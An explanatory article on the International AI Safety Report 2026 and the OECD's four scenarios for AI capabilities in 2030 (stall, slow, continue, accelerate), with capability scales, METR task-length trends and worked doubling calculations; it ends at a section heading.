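# Scenarios for AI to 2030 in the International AI Safety Report 2026

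## What is the report, and what does it say about 2030?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and how developers and governments might manage them. It was published on 3 February 2026, ahead of an intergovernmental AI summit in India. Its conclusion says that the technology's overall trajectory "remains deeply uncertain", and that by 2030 progress could plateau near the level of late 2025, slow down, hold steady or accelerate dramatically. The report describes this uncertainty, more than any single risk, as the fundamental challenge.

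The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that current trends are consistent with continued improvement in AI, and that most experts expect it. Its contributors largely agree that capabilities have risen faster than many experts anticipated, but they find little consensus on which pace of improvement is most likely from here.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes the difficulty of forecasting AI progress to gaps in the evidence. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a particular ability will appear, or when adding more resources will stop producing gains. There is no good evidence on whether data, energy, chips and capital can keep up with demand, and hardly any on what happens once AI systems take over part of AI research. Companies have announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which shows that they expect further gains but not that those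 gains will happen.

### Who wrote it, and where its evidence stops

The report originated in November 2023, when governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the work. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl lead a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

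Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated the members of an Expert Advisory Panel. The nominators include China but not the United States, where, according to the report, developers build most frontier models. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writing team has full discretion over the text. Representatives of companies whose prospects are at issue (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) also reviewed a draft but had no veto.

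The report makes no specific policy recommendations. It comes close to advice when it calls contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", because governments can underestimate abilities that emerge quickly or overreact to technical advances that never turn into practical uses.

The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, and the OECD paper behind its four scenarios uses information available up to October 2025. As a result, a central number in the report was out of date almost as soon as it was published. That number is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI systems complete about half the time, and it is one of the most cited measures of progress. The report puts it at just over two hours, while the UK Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), gives 12 hours for February 2026, the month the report came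 out. The Office warns that this measure covers particular kinds of task at partial reliability, and that it does not imply the same autonomy on other tasks.

### What the technology is

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess or only ranks search results. A model is the trained core of a system, and the system is what people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Training and running a model both take computing power, or "compute", and much of the argument about 2030 is about how much compute developers will have and what they will gain from it.

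Developers begin with pretraining. They expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For most of the past decade, developers got better models mainly by using more data, more compute and bigger models at this stage.

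More recently they have found large gains in what comes afterwards. In reasoning training, developers give a pretrained model problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics or computer code, and reward it for getting them right. The model then learns to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Inference-time scaling is a companion technique: developers allow the model more compute while it is answering, so that it can work through more steps or try several routes. ("Inference" is simply the running of a model after training.)

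The report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line, explaining that sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model listed candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), checked each against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean, but it needed more compute to do so.

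The first Key Update, a shorter report issued between the yearly editions, uses "reasoning" to mean observable changes in how models process information, without implying consciousness or human-like thought (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Whether these changes amount to reasoning in a deeper sense is disputed. For 2030, the more practical question is whether the technique works outside mathematics and programming, where most of the evidence for it comes from.

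Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer's file system, and add software that lets it plan and act over many steps. The result is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal with little human oversight. For example, an agent could compare fares and book tickets for a trip rather than only suggest an itinerary. Much of the difference between the modest and dramatic scenarios for 2030 is how long an agent can work before a person has to step in.

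### How anyone measures progress

Most claims about how fast AI is improving rely on benchmarks, which are standardised tests with a fixed set of tasks. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has more than 2,500 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. Models released in early 2024 answered fewer than 5% of them correctly, and by August 2025 the best had reached about 26%, according to the first Key Update by Bengio and colleagues.

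Scores like these can mislead. If the test questions were in the training data, a model may be remembering answers instead of working them out. The same update describes an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, in which models' output overlapped word for word with the benchmark by up to 35%, compared with only 18% on similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. This suggests memorisation. Benchmark problems also tend to be neater than those people face at work. Mathematics tests have clear answers and established methods, whereas people at work often have incomplete information and several reasonable options.

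Tests made before release do not reliably predict how an AI system will perform, or what risks it will pose, once people use it. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". Abilities are also uneven. In 2025, leading systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. This limits what any outlook for 2030 can predict. According to the report, even if researchers could predict benchmark scores perfectly, the real-world effects would remain highly uncertain.

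### Scenarios and forecasts

The report contains both scenarios, which describe plausible futures without giving them probabilities, and forecasts, which estimate how likely something is. One forecast it cites comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, in which experts saw a 50% chance that AI models would solve 75% of a set of undergraduate-level mathematics problems by 2030. In time, one can check how accurate such forecasters are. The report also describes a scenario in which progress has stalled by 2030, but gives no probability for it.

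Readers can easily mistake a third kind of statement for a forecast. Bengio and colleagues write that if task lengths keep growing at the rate seen up to 2025, AI systems will complete well-scoped software tasks of several days by 2030. This projection extends the trend but leaves open how likely it is to last.

Governments can use descriptions of possible futures to test policies, even without probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that under deep uncertainty even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that more data or calculation will not resolve it. Officials can still examine how a policy would hold up in several quite different futures. For example, a training programme for office workers might look sensible if AI progress slows and hopeless if it speeds up, which is useful to know before anyone knows how likely each future is.

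Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed the report's four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They state that the scenarios are "not predictions" and assign them no probabilities, so having four scenarios does not mean that each has a 25% chance. They claim only that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of them. The experts they consulted agreed, and said they had low confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

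This is a fairly weak claim, and its drawback is that the scenarios as a set can hardly turn out wrong. They range from a plateau at roughly the level of 2025 to systems that broadly surpass human abilities, and it is hard to imagine a 2030 outside that range. But each scenario also describes what AI systems can do and how they came to do it, and readers can check those details against events.

### How the official scenarios became more specific

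The British Government Office for Science had tried something similar in 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts and quickly drew up five scenarios for the Bletchley summit, which it later published as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The team started from five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. Taking two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

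The resulting scenarios had names like "AI 'Wild West'" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". The Office left out largely benign scenarios because it wanted ministers to test their policies against difficult ones. Capability was one of five variables and was scored from 1 to 5, but the summaries describe it in phrases such as "moderately capable systems". An official could learn a fair amount from them about the politics and economics of each scenario, but much less about what the AI could do.

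The international series began with the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published in May 2024. One of its forewords noted that experts disagreed about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, especially of future systems. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. A year later, Bengio and colleagues judged that events had been largely consistent with the rapid progress outlined in that edition.

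By then a yearly report had proved too slow. Bengio explained in the first Key Update that significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. That update appeared on 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and what they meant for several risks. The second followed on 25 November and covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

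In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that the team drew on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present "more specific scenarios and forecasts", which are meant to help policymakers understand the range of potential outcomes despite the uncertainty. The OECD's four scenarios are called progress stalls, progress slows, progress continues and progress accelerates. They are more specific than the British set mainly because they measure capability on nine separate scales, from language to robotics, instead of a single one. Ownership and geopolitics, which helped define the British scenarios, do not define the OECD's.

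The OECD paper and the report are both dated 3 February 2026, and they are not independent of each other. Hobbs and colleagues thank Clare and Prunkl for their input and list Bengio among the outside experts who made substantial contributions. The agreement between the report and the paper that all four scenarios are plausible is therefore more or less a single judgement. The OECD paper is also a working paper, which sets out its authors' opinions and not the official position of the OECD or its member countries.

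The series appears to have added nothing on the trajectory of AI since February 2026. When Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised its page for the *First key update* (2025) on 1 June 2026, it counted only two updates, both from 2025.

On 15 June 2026 the British Government Office for Science replaced its old scenarios with five new ones, grouped by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. It now describes AI's capability by comparison with people. In the scenarios where progress slows, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. Where progress continues, it matches most humans at most of these tasks, and in the one scenario where progress takes off, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Like the OECD, the Office declines to estimate how likely each scenario is.

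But it has no scenario in which progress stalls, and its key findings include that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". Newer evidence may partly explain this, but probably not fully, because the 2023 set had no complete standstill either. Even in the Office's "AI Disappoints" scenario, capabilities had improved somewhat. The two bodies also differ less than the labels suggest. If progress stalls, the OECD team still expects companies to spread existing AI and build new applications with it, and the Office counts gains from integrating AI systems in new ways as gains in capability.

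## What does each of the four scenarios describe?

To build the four scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research on how AI has improved and what might hold it back, interviewed nine experts, and refined their drafts after comments from the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. Delegations from nine countries also contributed. The team used standard strategic foresight methods to develop this material into scenarios for 2030, such as horizon scanning (looking for early signs of change) and driver mapping (identifying the forces behind a trend).

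They also extended measured trends in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, making a different assumption about the trend for each scenario. This helped to make the scenarios concrete and consistent, but the team relied mainly on the literature and the experts.

The nine interviewees are specialists in computer science or robotics. Eight work at universities, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Osaka roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. The ninth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the UK's AI Security Institute. The team asked them what AI systems would be able to do reliably by 2030, what they would still be unable to do, how much human help they would need, and whether different abilities would improve together. The experts expected faster progress in mathematics, programming, other well-defined problems and software agents that work on a computer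 than in robotics, creativity, long-term planning and open-ended work whose results are hard to check. Progress is uneven in this way in all four scenarios.

Besides Bengio, the interviewees include six senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, one of whom is Russell. Choosing only technical specialists also has a drawback, because each scenario depends partly on investment, energy supply and public opinion, and computer scientists may not be the best people to ask about those.

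### Nine scales of ability

Each scenario uses the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities, to describe what AI can do. Each scale runs from level 1, which covers problems that AI researchers have already solved, to level 5, which covers everything people can do in that area.

Two of the OECD's nine scales cover language and vision. Social interaction is the ability to read and respond to social cues, including in groups and over time. Problem solving covers reasoning in several steps, such as analysing, predicting and explaining. Creativity means producing things that are valuable, new and surprising. Metacognition is a system's ability to judge its own reasoning, including how sure it should be, what it does not know, and which information matters. Knowledge, learning and memory covers how a system acquires, stores and retrieves information. Physical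 manipulation is handling objects, and robotic intelligence is the ability to act independently in a natural environment, which draws on nearly all the other abilities at once. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the published set.

The OECD illustrates the levels with example tasks. For metacognition, an assistant at level 2 can do a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, replace out-of-stock products, and ask the customer only when in doubt. At level 3, a robot encounters an unfamiliar kind of door handle and has to look up how it works or experiment. At level 4, an assistant doing paperwork has to work out whether it has all the required attachments or needs to ask someone for them.

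According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. A rating marks the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably, so an occasional better result does not count. Researchers have tested language and vision for decades but have few formal tests of social interaction or creativity, so the experts had to use their judgement in those areas.

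The table gives the OECD's ratings for late 2024 and the hypothetical levels that Hobbs and colleagues assign to 2030.

| Capability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if progress continues | 2030 if progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
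| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No single AI system had all the scores in the first column. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) scored highest in language. AlphaZero, a Google program best known for teaching itself chess and Go, scored highest in creativity because its solutions surprise people. In problem solving, older programs that follow explicit logical rules reached level 2, while language models reached only level 1 because they were brittle and made things up. The scores for 2030 likewise show the best that any AI system might achieve, so a firm could find that no product on sale combines them. The experts thought it plausible that specialised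 models would continue to exist alongside general ones.

The levels are also only ranks, so the step from 4 to 5 may be much bigger than the step from 2 to 3, and an average over the nine scales would mean very little. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, an inconsistency that the OECD plans to address. The example tasks do not always get harder from one level to the next. At level 5 in metacognition, the top of the scale, the assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse, or something similar, and email it to someone called Jason. Many office workers would find that easier than the paperwork at level 4. The OECD acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with its judgements.

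### Progress stalls

In the first scenario, AI stops improving soon after 2025, so the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though developers have made them easier to use and built them into more products. The systems handle text, speech, images and video, answer questions from a huge store of knowledge, and manage some university-level mathematics. They quickly finish a range of tasks that would take a person hours. But they still invent facts, lose track of what they are doing in long or complicated work, and perform poorly on unfamiliar problems. Their memory is limited to keeping notes and processing a lot of text at once. Robots manage only simple tasks in tightly controlled places, or harder ones after extensive task-specific training.

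These systems need a lot of help. People have to write detailed instructions, supply the background and check the results.

Suppose an electrical firm with eight staff wants to bid to rewire a primary school. (This example is an illustration and does not come from the OECD paper.) The council's tender documents run to 60 pages. The firm has to submit a price, a safety plan, insurance certificates and two references, and someone has to look at the building. If progress stalls, the owner can use AI to get a summary of the documents and a decent draft of the safety plan within minutes. But she has to ask for each piece separately, paste in the firm's prices and past projects, and check that the draft doesn't cite a wiring regulation that doesn't exist. She saves time on the writing but still has to put the bid together herself.

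Hobbs and colleagues describe several routes to this outcome. Larger models and more reasoning training might stop bringing gains. Developers might be unable to obtain more compute or data, or investors might pull out. In each case, no new invention restarts progress as the transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models) and reasoning training did. Public caution or government policy could also halt development, deliberately or not.

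The team also gives reasons to doubt that progress would stop completely. Judging by the past, researchers will probably make at least some useful inventions between 2025 and 2030, and larger models would bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. Progress would therefore stop only if several disappointments happened at once.

The historical analogue is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Close to the speed of sound, drag rises so steeply that flying faster is impractical for passenger travel. Air travel kept growing for decades without faster aircraft, and the OECD team likewise expects companies to keep finding uses for AI even if it stops improving. The comparison is less useful for judging whether AI will stall, because aircraft engineers knew which physical barrier limited them, while nobody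 has yet identified a comparable one for AI.

### Progress slows

In the second scenario, AI keeps improving, but more slowly than before 2025. Bengio and colleagues compare the systems of 2030 to useful assistants that answer expert-level questions on any topic and only occasionally invent facts. The systems can reason at the level of a researcher about clearly structured problems in mathematics and science. They can also keep working on tasks that would take a person hours or days, correct errors along the way, and interact to a limited extent with people and online services.

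People still define the task, give detailed guidance and review the important decisions. The main weakness is that systems struggle to learn new skills once they are in use, although they can store key facts and find them again. A company that wants a system to work differently has to fine-tune it, or train it further on suitable examples, though this is simpler than it was in 2025. Robots remain mostly in places such as warehouses and laboratories, where they take on more complex work.

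The owner of the electrical firm can now hand over the tender as a single task. She points the system to the council's documents and a folder of old bids. It fills in the forms, drafts the safety plan, emails a wholesaler for cable prices and returns a nearly complete bid. She sets the price and reads everything before it goes out. She should also check that no attachments are missing, because AI reaches only level 3 metacognition in this scenario, and checking that paperwork is complete is the OECD's example of level 4. If the firm loses because its safety plan was too vague, the system can record that, but it will not get much better at writing bids through experience.

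Only four of the nine scores, those for language, social interaction, problem solving and metacognition, are higher than in late 2024, each by one level. Hobbs and colleagues expect the other abilities to improve too, but by less than a full level, so the table understates the difference between the first and second scenarios. Memory, for example, is clearly better in the description but still has a score of 3.

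Progress slows because existing methods mature. Researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and larger models and more reasoning training help less than developers had hoped. Weaker gains can then slow progress further, because investors earn lower returns and invest less, so developers can no longer expand their compute and data as quickly. Shortages of energy, chips or data would have a similar effect, as would public caution.

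The discovery of antibiotics is a fairly good analogue for this scenario. Researchers found new ones rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, but then discoveries slowed because the existing search methods had turned up most of what was easy to find. Antibiotics remained useful, but researchers lacked equally productive new methods for finding more.

### Progress continues

If progress continues, AI improves as remarkably between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025. Bengio and colleagues compare the resulting systems to expert collaborators. They can carry out many entirely digital professional projects that would take a person about a month, such as developing a piece of software. They work much faster than people, are highly reliable, and outclass professionals in many kinds of structured reasoning.

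People set the direction and the limits, and the systems often work on their own within them. The systems can deal with many different people and maintain relationships with them over time. They also learn on the job to some extent. Developers get reasonably close to the continuous learning that people do by combining very large context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) with databases of key facts and regular, automatic retraining. Robots can do some complex tasks outside factories and warehouses, including some that involve people. But AI is noticeably worse at solving problems in physical and complicated social settings than in digital ones.

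The owner of the electrical firm no longer has to bring the system a tender. She can tell it to look for public contracts within 50 kilometres, keep the profit margin above 10%, and submit nothing without her approval. The system finds the school job, prepares the bid and asks the council about an unclear drawing. It also detects that the firm's insurance certificate will expire before the work begins, and asks the office manager for a new one. Its drafts improve after a few unsuccessful bids. Somebody from the firm probably still visits the school, since these systems have more trouble in places like an old building full of undocumented wiring.

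In this scenario, developers have to overcome many of the weaknesses that limit AI in the first two scenarios, including those in memory, planning and creativity, either by refining existing methods or by inventing new ones. They also need compute and data to keep growing at recent rates until 2030. Hobbs and colleagues add that rapid technical progress could coincide with slower adoption and falling public acceptance.

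Their analogue is Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades. It shows that exponential improvement can last much longer than the five years considered here. However, it is an unusually successful trend, chosen with hindsight. Aircraft speed and antibiotic discovery also improved quickly for a while before slowing.

### Progress accelerates

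In the fourth scenario, AI improves faster from 2025 to 2030 than in the five years before, and it matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities. AI systems can do almost any professional task that people do on a computer, however long or complex, and they do it faster and very reliably. They work towards broad strategic goals and can reconsider them when circumstances change. They learn continuously, thanks to breakthroughs in how they store and retrieve information. They also fit easily into human social settings.

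Bengio and colleagues compare these systems to human-level remote workers. That somewhat understates the scenario, because the OECD team describes them as outclassing experts in almost all forms of reasoning.

In digital work, such systems can manage with very little human help, though they may still get a lot of it. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the amount of human involvement is partly a design choice, so a company could keep a person in charge of every major decision even if its AI did not need one.

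At the electrical firm, AI could take over all the work of winning contracts. It might find that school contracts pay badly and propose maintenance agreements with local factories instead. It would then find the customers, negotiate, set prices and learn from every result. The owner could approve each step, or only the plan for the year. But her electricians might still wire the buildings. Robots in this scenario handle complex work in many industries, but they largely lag behind people except at jobs they were developed for. That is why physical manipulation and robotic intelligence are the only two capabilities that score below 5.

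In this scenario, according to Hobbs and colleagues, progress accelerates because larger training runs and more reasoning training keep producing gains, researchers make new breakthroughs, and AI systems contribute more and more to developing their successors. Rising investment, rapid adoption or government support could also speed up progress.

The analogue is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. This is good evidence that a breakthrough in method can speed up a trend that was already fast. But it is little evidence about the most distinctive part of the scenario, AI that helps to build better AI, because sequencing machines did not design their successors.

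### Eight variants

The four main scenarios all assume that abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative speeds, with language ahead and robotics behind. Hobbs and colleagues add two variants to each scenario, mostly to show what happens if some abilities speed up or slow down relative to others.

If progress stalls, AI might still become a better narrow tool. In this variant, problem solving rises from 2 to 3 because developers train systems intensively in fields such as coding, theorem proving or medical diagnosis. The skill does not carry over well to other fields, and the systems cannot chain tasks together to reach a larger goal. In the "simple AI agents" variant, metacognition rises from 2 to 3 instead. These agents track their own progress well enough to do simple computer tasks by themselves, though they remain poor at new kinds of problem. At the electrical firm, a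 narrow tool might calculate the load on every cable correctly, while a simple agent could download the council's forms and fill in the routine ones.

If progress slows, robots might do better than the main scenario suggests. The "simple robots" variant raises both physical scores from 2 to 3, so that robots can carry out several steps in a row despite clutter or changes in lighting and weather. In the "socially limited AI" variant, social interaction scores lower than in the main scenario, remaining at 2. Such a system can analyse a social situation described in writing, but it has trouble following several people at once or keeping a consistent personality when someone tries to manipulate it.

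The two variants of "progress continues" show that some weaknesses lower other scores and some do not. In "forgetful AI", developers fail to find a good substitute for continual learning, and the score for knowledge and memory stays at 3 instead of reaching 4. This also lowers problem solving from 4 to 3 and social interaction from 3 to 2, since both depend on remembering what happened earlier. In "digital-only AI", the two physical scores stay at 2 and vision stays at 3, but the other six scores are the same as in "progress continues". The limits of digital-only AI would hardly affect the electrical firm's tender, but with forgetful AI the owner might have to explain her prices and customers again for every bid.

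The last two variants, which Hobbs and colleagues call speculative, go beyond the main scenario. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. OpenAI defines it as systems that match or exceed people at most economically valuable work. The OECD team defines it as level 5 on all nine scales, so robotics, which lags behind the other capabilities, must also reach that level. By this standard, even "progress accelerates" falls just short of AGI.

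In the superintelligence variant, AI exceeds level 5 on every scale except the two physical ones, where it stays at 5. It could do the same intellectual work as people but faster, more accurately or in larger amounts, or it could do kinds of work that people cannot do at all. The team thinks this would probably require algorithms that use compute and data much more efficiently. The scores are not much help here because the scales don't describe any level above 5. The OECD has said that future versions of the scales may cover abilities beyond human ones.

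The variants make the four scenarios overlap more than their names suggest. In the "simple robots" variant, overall progress has slowed, but the physical scores match those in "progress continues". In the "forgetful AI" variant, AI is as creative as in the main version of "progress continues", but its memory score is the same as in 2024. Someone who judged overall progress by robots in the first variant, or by a long conversation with a chatbot in the second, could easily pick the wrong scenario.

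### The scores date from 2024

The OECD completed its ratings in November 2024. They leave out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which the OECD planned to rate in the next edition. It promised an update for early 2026 but does not appear to have published revised scores.

However, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares the scales with what different occupations require. Current AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. It is furthest from meeting those of jobs that involve judgement in context, understanding other people, complex decisions and responsibility. In the electrical firm, this roughly means that AI is closer to being able to fill in the council's forms than to being able to decide whether the job is worth bidding for.

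The age of the ratings matters most for the scenario in which progress stalls. Hobbs and colleagues give that scenario the scores of late 2024, but the systems they describe are like those of 2025, including reasoning models. Level 3 on the OECD's problem-solving scale includes mathematical and scientific problems in everyday language, like the word problems in standardised tests. The best systems of 2025 may well have reached that level, at least in mathematics, although the OECD requires reliable performance and level 3 also involves some social reasoning.

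If an update raised both problem solving and metacognition to 3, AI would already have the combined improvements of the "narrow tool" and "simple agents" variants. Its scores would then differ from those of "progress slows" by only one level in language and one in social interaction. A plateau at the 2025 level could therefore have almost the same scores as five more years of slow progress, so the written descriptions are a more reliable guide than the numbers.

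### One scenario can follow another

Hobbs and colleagues do not claim that the scenarios cover every possible future. AI could advance rapidly until 2027, for example, and then plateau. By 2030 this would look like "progress stalls" to anyone following the latest releases, but the systems could be far more capable than that scenario describes. A slow period could also come before a fast one. Some of the experts expected fairly slow progress until 2030 but still thought AI would reach the level of "progress accelerates" in later decades.

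Each scenario therefore combines a speed with an end point, but in reality a given speed may not lead to the end point it is paired with. The end point determines what AI can do in 2030, while the speed is a not very reliable clue to what will happen next. If progress were rapid until 2027 and then plateaued, the electrical firm might have a system that prepares most of a bid by itself, but wait years for one that learns from the firm's lost bids.

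## How long a task could AI complete in 2030?

Besides capability scores, Hobbs and colleagues give each scenario a length for the tasks that AI systems complete, which readers can check well before 2030. This length is the time people need for the tasks, so it measures difficulty in units that are easy to picture. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a system with a task length of two hours may work for only half an hour.

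### How METR measures task length

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. They collected about 170 software and research tasks, from bug fixes that take minutes to new features that take days, and had professionals attempt them. According to a review of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they measured each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it. If three engineers finished in one, two and four hours, the task would count as two hours long, slightly less than the ordinary average. They then gave the same tasks to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025.

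Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results. One can write it like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the model's task length at 50% success. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, h is 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its task length at 80% success is 26 minutes, so b is about 0.83.

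A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may consistently complete some of them and consistently fail others. METR gave GPT-5 several attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR hires have about five years' experience on average, but no prior familiarity with each task. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need in their usual job. The owner of the electrical firm in the earlier example might need a day to write a tender that would take a newly hired estimator most of a week. METR's method would measure the tender by the estimator's time.

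Between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the length of tasks that AI models could complete with 50% success rose from two seconds to 50 minutes. That is about ten and a half doublings in six years, or one every seven months. Both the International AI Safety Report and the OECD paper rely on this doubling time.

### Seven kinds of task

The data are best for software, but Hobbs and colleagues also used METR's figures for six other kinds of task. The table shows their starting values and doubling times at 50% success, followed by the task lengths they published for mid-2030.

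| Kind of task | Starting length (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if progress continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 | 2.5 | 1 day | >1 month | 1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 119 | 2.9 | 3 hours | 17 days | >1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 | 7 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Autonomous driving | 93 | 20 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
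| Computer use | 1.8 | 4 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | >1 month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 | 5 | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 | 6 | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |

The doubling time soon matters more than the starting point. The length of computer-use tasks that AI can complete starts at less than two minutes, far behind software tasks, but overtakes them by 2030 if progress continues, because it doubles every four months instead of every seven. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the trends outside software are based on less data. The driving figure also measures something different: how long a car can go without a person intervening, which has more to do with endurance than difficulty.

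Some entries look wrong. The entry for scientific questions is "1 month" if progress continues but more than a month if it slows, which cannot be right. Both should be well over a month at these rates, so the first entry is probably missing a ">" sign. The driving and web navigation figures for "progress continues" are higher than the rounded inputs imply. Counting from October 2025, they should be about 11 hours for driving and four days for web navigation. Perhaps the team counted from an earlier date for these tasks. The software figures do follow from the inputs.

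### Working out the software figures

From October 2025, the cut-off for the OECD team's evidence, 56 months remain until mid-2030. The calculation starts at 137 minutes, and the first doubling takes seven months. Each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, so n doublings take

7 × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r) months.

If progress continues, r is 1 and every doubling takes seven months, so there are eight doublings in 56 months. These multiply the starting value by 256, to about 35,000 minutes.

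If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so r is 1.3. The first doubling takes 7 months, the second 9.1, the third 11.8 and the fourth 15.4. Together they take 43 of the 56 months, and the fifth would take another 20. Task length therefore doubles about 4.7 times by mid-2030, reaching about 3,500 minutes.

If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so r is 0.9. The doubling times (7 months, 6.3, 5.7 and so on) would add up to only 70 months even if there were infinitely many of them, so the curve becomes infinite in August 2031. It passes one month, the longest task length the OECD team is willing to project, in early 2029 and reaches 5.4 million minutes, or about 45 years of full-time work, by mid-2030.

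If progress stalls, task length still doubles once after October 2025, to 274 minutes, and then stays there.

The next table adds three values of r that the OECD did not use for its main scenarios, to show how much the projected task length for 2030 depends on r.

| Change in doubling time with each doubling | Doublings by mid-2030 | Task length (minutes) | In eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% longer (progress slows) | 4.7 | 3,500 | 7 |
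| 10% longer | 6.2 | 9,800 | 21 |
| No change (progress continues) | 8 | 35,000 | 73 |
| 3% shorter | 9.0 | 71,000 | 147 |
| 10% shorter (progress accelerates) | 15.3 | 5.4 million | 11,300 |
| 12.5% shorter | unlimited | infinite | infinite |

If each doubling comes 12.5% faster than the last, instead of 10%, the projected task length for 2030 goes from very large to infinite. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and test other values. At 30%, the scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it could arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration by 2037.

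The team does not state what task length would count as reaching the "progress accelerates" scenario. Its dates are consistent with a threshold of roughly 20 doublings, or about a million times the task length of 2025, which would be at least two centuries of work for one person. But the team also argues that task length stops being a useful indicator beyond about a month, so the dates depend on task lengths well outside the range it considers useful.

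Past data offer some guidance about r. METR compared different curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date, as the curve for "progress accelerates" does. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and METR acknowledges that small differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. Growth could therefore fit an exponential well up to 2025 and still plateau in 2028.

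### How long is a day, and how reliable is a success?

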